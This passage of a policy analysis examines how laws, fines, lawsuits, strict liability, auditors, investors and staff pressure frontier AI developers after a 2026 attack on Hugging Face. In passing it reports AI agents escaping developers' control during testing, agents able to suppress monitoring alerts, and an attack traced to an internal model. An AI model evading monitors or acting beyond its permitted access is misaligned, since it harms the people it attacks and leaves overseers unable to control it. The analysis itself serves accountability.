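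SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share what it receives with directors every quarter. This might have helped at OpenAI, where leaders dealing with one incident in July did not know about an earlier one. But only about six weeks passed between the first sign of trouble and the attack, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late.

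These protections apply only to employees whose work involves the risk of critical incidents. An older California law protects other employees who report violations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the new protections and excluded contractors entirely. Contractors build some of the developers' tests, including the one that mistakenly gave Anthropic's models internet access. The new rules cover reports to managers and the government, but not to journalists or outside researchers.

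The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory for all five companies and carries penalties for violations.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
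|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU's AI Act | In force for these models; fines possible since August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

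### How large the fines are

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. As a share of that, California's maximum fine for one violation is

$1 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.01%

Lawmakers originally planned a maximum fine of $10 million but cut it to $1 million before passing the law. OpenAI earned $1 million about every 13 minutes, so even the original maximum would have been little more than two hours of its revenue. New York made a similar cut to the fines in its RAISE Act. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) reproduces an earlier text that allowed fines of up to $10 million, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) has the current, lower limits.

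The European fine is the only one of the three that rises with revenue, but it is based on the previous year's revenue, so it is a smaller share of a fast-growing company's current revenue. If a company's revenue triples, 3% of last year's revenue is 1% of this year's. If revenue grows twelvefold, as Anthropic's quarterly revenue did, it is 0.25%. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market. That could matter more than any fine because, like the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo, it would make growth depend on fixing the problem.

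### Whether the laws have changed anything

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety policy. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company with a vaguer policy is harder to accuse of breaking it. In September, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said that OpenAI might have violated the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

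California also has no systematic way to check whether developers comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* counters that experts have not yet agreed on what counts as dangerous behavior in an AI model, so the state should gather information before it imposes technical rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a first step that produces evidence, but recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports the criticism of the law more than the defense, because the law was meant to gather evidence but did not require a report on the most informative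 incident of the year.

OpenAI changed its public position after the attack. In August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The following month, it supported two new state laws on AI auditing. The attack and the criticism that followed were probably the main cause, because the existing law had required little of OpenAI.

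Congress could still override the states. In June, two House members, one from each party, drafted a bill that would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The new Congress is more willing to pass strict rules, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that they would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. But after Anthropic disclosed its models' behavior on government websites in October, even this administration ordered frontier developers to disclose any known incidents of this kind immediately and help the organizations affected. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, called this the closest the administration had come to a mandate.

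### Subpoenas and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena carries no penalty in itself, and its immediate burden is mostly on lawyers' and managers' time. But Anthropic has acknowledged that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

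On November 12, several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI's parent company from developing more advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on AI's danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). It seeks more from the companies than any other outside pressure does, but it also seems the least likely to succeed, because a judge would have to halt much of an industry based largely on harm that has not happened.

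California's own suit, filed four days later, concerns harm that did happen. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It wants court orders to make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

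How much OpenAI might pay depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If each of the 53 others were one violation, the penalty would be

53 × 2 × $2,500 = $265,000

OpenAI took in that much revenue in less than four minutes. If the court instead counted every misled customer and found a million, the penalty would be $5 billion, or half a quarter's revenue. The demand that OpenAI give up its profits may bring in little, because the company is losing money. A court order that delayed tests or releases could cost the company far more.

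In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and listed the safeguards and reports it had produced since July. Most of those steps came before the state announced its investigation in September, so the suit did not cause them. But the investigation may already have uncovered incidents the public didn't know about. If the state's figures are right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had, though the difference might partly reflect how each side defines a loss of control.

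The lawsuit could also help establish how commercial success affected OpenAI's decisions. If it gets far enough for the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages, the public may learn what executives thought about the risk when they answered the two worried employees, and whether they were considering revenue, a rival or a release date.

### Strict liability

In most accident cases, victims have to prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn gives the example of a pet tiger. In many places, the owner is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, even if the owner took precautions.

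Proving carelessness is especially hard for people outside an AI developer, since they cannot see its tests or alerts. Suppose monitoring costs $20 million a year and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1%. If victims could prove carelessness only a quarter of the time, a company without monitoring would expect to pay

0.05 × 0.25 × $1 billion = $12.5 million

If monitoring would cost an AI developer $20 million, it makes no financial sense as a way to avoid a smaller fixed fine. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $50 million without monitoring and $10 million with it, so monitoring would be worth the money. Strict liability payments also rise with the size of the harm, so a company could not make them trivial just by growing, as it can with a fixed fine.

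These calculations use the true probability of an accident, but managers act on the probability they believe. If a clean record has convinced them that the chance is only 0.5%, they expect to lose at most $5 million and will not pay for monitoring even under strict liability. Strict liability also works poorly for the worst disasters, because the harm can exceed what the company and its insurers are able to pay.

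Kahn warns that strict liability might not improve safety, and that it might hold back open-source AI and push developers to compete with their own customers. Anyone can modify an open model after its release, so its developer would be paying for uses it cannot control. A developer that is liable for its customers' mistakes might prefer to replace the customers and run the whole service itself. Lawmakers could reduce these two problems by dividing responsibility according to who controlled the system, but that would bring back some of the arguments about fault that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

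New York's RAISE Act is much weaker. It does not give victims a new right to sue, and it still lets developers argue that someone else was responsible.

### Independent auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. Auditors would examine the whole organization, including how managers make safety decisions and how the company uses unreleased models. They would review internal documents, interview staff, and check how computing power was divided among different kinds of work. An audit like this might have tested Jan Leike's complaint that his safety team could not get enough computing power.

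The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells auditors to audits that could rule out any serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general. For the leading companies, they recommend soon moving to the second level, which gives auditors more confidential access and relies less on the company's word. Nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels.

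As of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers, like any other user. A few had seen more, such as a model's written reasoning or internal documents. Evaluators mostly tested what models could do and seldom examined safety culture. Companies took part voluntarily, under private contracts, and could influence what was published and when. METR's 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic went further, but still required the companies' agreement.

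Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an audit. Companies have more to fear from delays, leaks and bad results. If 50 specialists spent a year on an audit, at $1 million each, it would cost $50 million, or about 0.13% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Who pays auditors matters more than how much they are paid. The audited company usually pays, and Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. The danger is greater in frontier AI because it has so few developers to audit. An auditor with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a public body to oversee them. The Gujarat experiment suggests one option, in which every developer pays into a common fund and the overseer assigns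 auditors at random.

Independence is also difficult because the experts and the companies know each other so well. Mills reports distrust of some evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it. People also move between the groups. Of those who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves are common in a small field and do not mean that anyone's judgment was biased, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient.

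California has begun to regulate these auditors. In September it passed one law setting criteria for independent verification organizations and another requiring a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may perform the audits needed to comply with state law. A software trade association objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. A more immediate problem is that SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require a full audit. The registry is also more than two years away, and frontier developers release several new models a year.

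### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Nolan reports that the company's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning mainly protects Anthropic from investors who might later say that it hid the danger, and does not oblige the company to do anything about that danger.

Anthropic has unusual protections against shareholder pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public interest against profit. In 2023 it also announced a trust whose members would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose most of its board. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change that arrangement without the trustees' consent. These safeguards let directors put safety ahead of returns, but directors could still overlook a weakness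 when results are good.

Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but nine days later Nolan wrote that it had slipped closer to $1 trillion. The whole sector was falling. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the heavy selling of early November to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data center construction. None of these worries was about safety, so the fall does not show that investors were punishing unsafe companies.

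It may still show what happens to safety when results get worse. If success has let weak safety habits persist, we would expect managers to now respond faster to a given warning, as the less profitable airlines did after a crash. The claims about pressure and resources instead predict shorter tests, earlier releases and smaller safety teams. Cyert and March's theory also suggests that cuts are more likely at first, because managers who miss a financial target look for a financial remedy.

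Large fixed costs would make those cuts deeper. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 and has to spend 80 on computing power it has already ordered, leaving 20 for everything else. If revenue falls by 10%, only 10 is left, so its other spending must shrink by half. Anthropic, with about $895 billion of future commitments, could face something similar if its growth stopped, and safety staff would be easier to cut than signed contracts.

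The first evidence to the contrary is Anthropic's delay to its next model, which it announced on November 30, after its shares had fallen. But Anthropic had been planning a policy on the pace of development since October, and the lower share price did not reduce the $81.3 billion it had just raised. A better test would be a year in which revenue fell short of expectations and cash ran short. Outsiders could then compare how long the company tested each model, how many safety staff it kept, and how quickly it stopped work after a serious alert.

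### Customers, insurers and staff

Customers have given little sign of punishing unsafe developers. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the quarter of the Hugging Face attack. Mills says developers worry about losing customers to open models, which some people consider safer. But open models can also be cheaper, so a customer's switch to one would not be clear evidence of concern about safety.

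One explanation is that customers cannot tell which developer is safer. Brundage and colleagues point out that a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. Suppose customers would pay 5% more for a safe model, and safety costs the developer 3%. If customers know that one of two developers is safe but not which, they might pay each 2.5% extra. The careful developer then loses 0.5% and the careless one gains 2.5%. With a trustworthy audit, customers would pay the extra 5% only to the careful developer, which would gain 2%. Market discipline may therefore depend on regulators or auditors supplying the information first, as it did when OSHA's press releases exposed dangerous employers.

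Insurers could encourage safety by charging careless developers more. So far, some have instead excluded harm caused by AI from their policies because they can't reliably estimate the risk. Excluding all developers gives none of them a reason to be safer than its rivals. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require explicit cover from developers that sell to governments. Audits could then supply the data insurers need to set prices according to each developer's risk.

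Staff have had a larger effect. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some said personal conflicts also played a part. By 2026, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI. But the departure also gave OpenAI a strong rival, so it may have increased the competitive pressure that the founders' supporters now worry about.

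Anthropic is facing similar criticism from people who used to be its allies. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on AI that improves itself. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, spoke to them. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". If such views spread, Anthropic could lose its advantage in hiring people who care about safety. The protest has no clear connection to the delay Anthropic announced 11 days later.

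### Side effects of pressure

Punishing companies for incidents may teach them to disclose less. California's suit cites OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. The nonprofits similarly quote executives' public warnings. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that investigating less and publishing nothing is safer. AI regulators could reduce penalties for companies that report an incident early and raise them for those that conceal one, just as aviation protects people who promptly report honest mistakes. The state's figures of 80 and 27 incidents, if accurate, suggest that voluntary disclosure was already incomplete before anyone sued.

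Rules can also favor large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and only 0.05% for one earning $40 billion. OpenAI's request for a stronger law could therefore be partly an attempt to burden smaller competitors, though it could equally be a sincere response to the attack. SB 53 limits this problem by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its most demanding duties. The drawback is that a small developer with a powerful model can be just as dangerous as a large one.

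Developers might also move to places with weaker laws, or fall behind rivals already there. A company that moved would still have to follow the AI Act to sell its models in the EU, because the Act applies wherever the developer is based. The company could more easily move the training and testing of models used only inside the company, and the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model of that kind. A law that applies only when a company sells a model would do little about such tests, so governments would also need to agree on rules for development.
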